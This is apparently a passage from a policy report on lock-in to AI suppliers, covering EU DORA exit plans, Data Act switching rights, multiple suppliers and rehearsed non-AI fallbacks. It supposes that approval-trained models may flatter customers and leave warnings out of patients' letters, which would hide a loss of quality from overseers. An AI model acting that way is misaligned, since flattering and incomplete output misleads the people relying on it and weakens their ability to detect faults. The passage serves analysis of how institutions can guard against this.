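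The firm must also document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another supplier or back in-house. Article 30 requires its contract to include a transition period during which the supplier continues the service. Canada's government would have been much better off in 2016 if it had prepared and tested a comparable plan for Phoenix.

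DORA also lets EU authorities designate some suppliers as critical, based partly on whether real alternatives exist and on the cost, time and risk of moving data and work elsewhere. An overseer then assesses, among other things, whether customers can take their data and applications with them when they leave, and can recommend changes. This is a rare case of a regulator having to consider switching costs before anything has gone wrong.

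The definition of a computing service is broad enough to cover an AI model that a bank uses over the internet. An exit strategy must consider risks including a decline in the quality of the service. But a bank whose model flatters its customers might see satisfaction scores rise and so find no decline to act on.

DORA offers only limited protection against a fault that suppliers share. A bank could plan to replace one approval-trained model with another, or to run a similar model in-house. The articles on exit do not require the bank to keep people who can do the work. DORA also covers only finance, so it would not protect the hospital.

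### Switching rights under the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers in every industry the right to switch cloud providers. They can leave with no more than two months' notice, and the switch must typically be complete within another 30 days, according to PYMNTS. The rules cover online software as well as rented computing power, so they probably apply to most commercial AI services.

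Chizhik (2026) reports in *EU Data Act Makes Cloud Portability Mandatory* that providers can charge for switching until 12 January 2027, when the Act abolishes these fees, including charges for transferring data out.

PYMNTS notes that providers may still impose proportionate penalties for ending a contract early. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in July 2026 that it was unclear whether a customer could end a fixed-term contract early at all, or could only move its data.

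The European Commission has also proposed exemptions in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to another law firm, Taylor Wessing, the package would free providers from most switching duties for custom-made services under contracts from before 12 September 2025, and would also exempt smaller providers. Neither exemption would apply to rented computing infrastructure, and providers of custom-made services would still have to drop switching charges. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes the proposal as still contested in June, with a revised text before the Council and three draft reports in the European Parliament. If it passes, a hospital with an older, custom-built letter service could lose some of its current protection.

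The Data Act probably reduces entrenchment only modestly. If data-transfer fees make up $100,000 of the hospital's $5 million switching cost, abolishing them saves 2%. Chizhik makes the related point that a firm can plan a switch only if the way it built its systems allows one. The right to leave within three months would not have enabled the Pentagon to rebuild its workflows in that time, and it does not train anyone to work without AI.

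### Several suppliers

After removing Claude, the Pentagon decided to keep several suppliers, which protects it if one of them fails. Under DORA, financial firms are to consider such a strategy "where applicable", so not every firm has to have one.

Adding suppliers protects an institution less when their models can share a fault. Suppose each supplier's model has an independent 10% chance of a serious fault, and there is also a 5% chance that approval training has given every model the same fault. With one supplier, the institution has a 14.5% chance of having no sound model. With two, the chance falls to about 6%, and with three, to just over 5%. Adding more suppliers cannot bring it below 5%.

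An institution with two suppliers can also find faults by comparing their answers. If one model's letter includes a warning and the other's leaves it out, a doctor can check which is right. But comparing the letters would not reveal a warning that both leave out.

### Rehearsed fallbacks

A fallback that doesn't use approval-trained AI protects against a fault that every supplier's model shares. Regular rehearsals, such as a week in which the hospital's doctors write the letters themselves, would keep that fallback working. The hospital could also compare the doctors' letters with the model's, which may leave out some warnings that the doctors include.

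In the illustrative model, suppose rehearsals cost 2 a year and halve the growth of the switching cost. After six years the hospital has spent 12 on rehearsals, ignoring interest, and switching would cost 112 instead of 502. If a serious fault is then found, correcting it yields a gain of 88, whereas without rehearsals the correction would not be worth its cost. The rehearsals are worth their cost if the chance of such a fault is above about 14%.

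Managers who bear only a tenth of the harm would see no such benefit, because they would refuse to pay even 112. Rehearsals may therefore need to be backed by a rule, a regulator or the prospect of lawsuits. DORA's duty to test exit plans could be a model, if a similar rule for AI also required the test to include working without AI.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Helps with a supplier-level switch | Helps with a class-level switch |
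|---|---|---|---|
| DORA exit plans | In force for EU financial firms | Yes | Only if the plan includes people or a different kind of system |
| Data Act switching rights | In force, with fees ending on 12 January 2027 | Yes | Slightly, by making it easier to recover data |
| Several suppliers | Usually the customer's choice | Yes | No, and it may encourage more reliance |
| Rehearsed work without AI | Usually the institution's choice | Yes, as cover during the change | Yes |

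An institution can also limit how fast its dependence grows. Regulators told banks to stop signing new LIBOR contracts before the rate ended, which left fewer to convert. A hospital that suspected a fault could stop using its model for new kinds of letters while it investigated. This would limit how fast its switching costs grew without interrupting existing services, so managers could do it before they were sure the fault was real.

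Even a well-rehearsed fallback may be too small. If the model writes 600 letters a day and the doctors can write 200, a shutdown leaves 400 patients a day without a letter. The hospital could decide in advance which letters the doctors would write first, such as those that change a patient's medicine, and send the other patients a standard form. A rehearsal would test whether 200 is realistic and whether the form is good enough.
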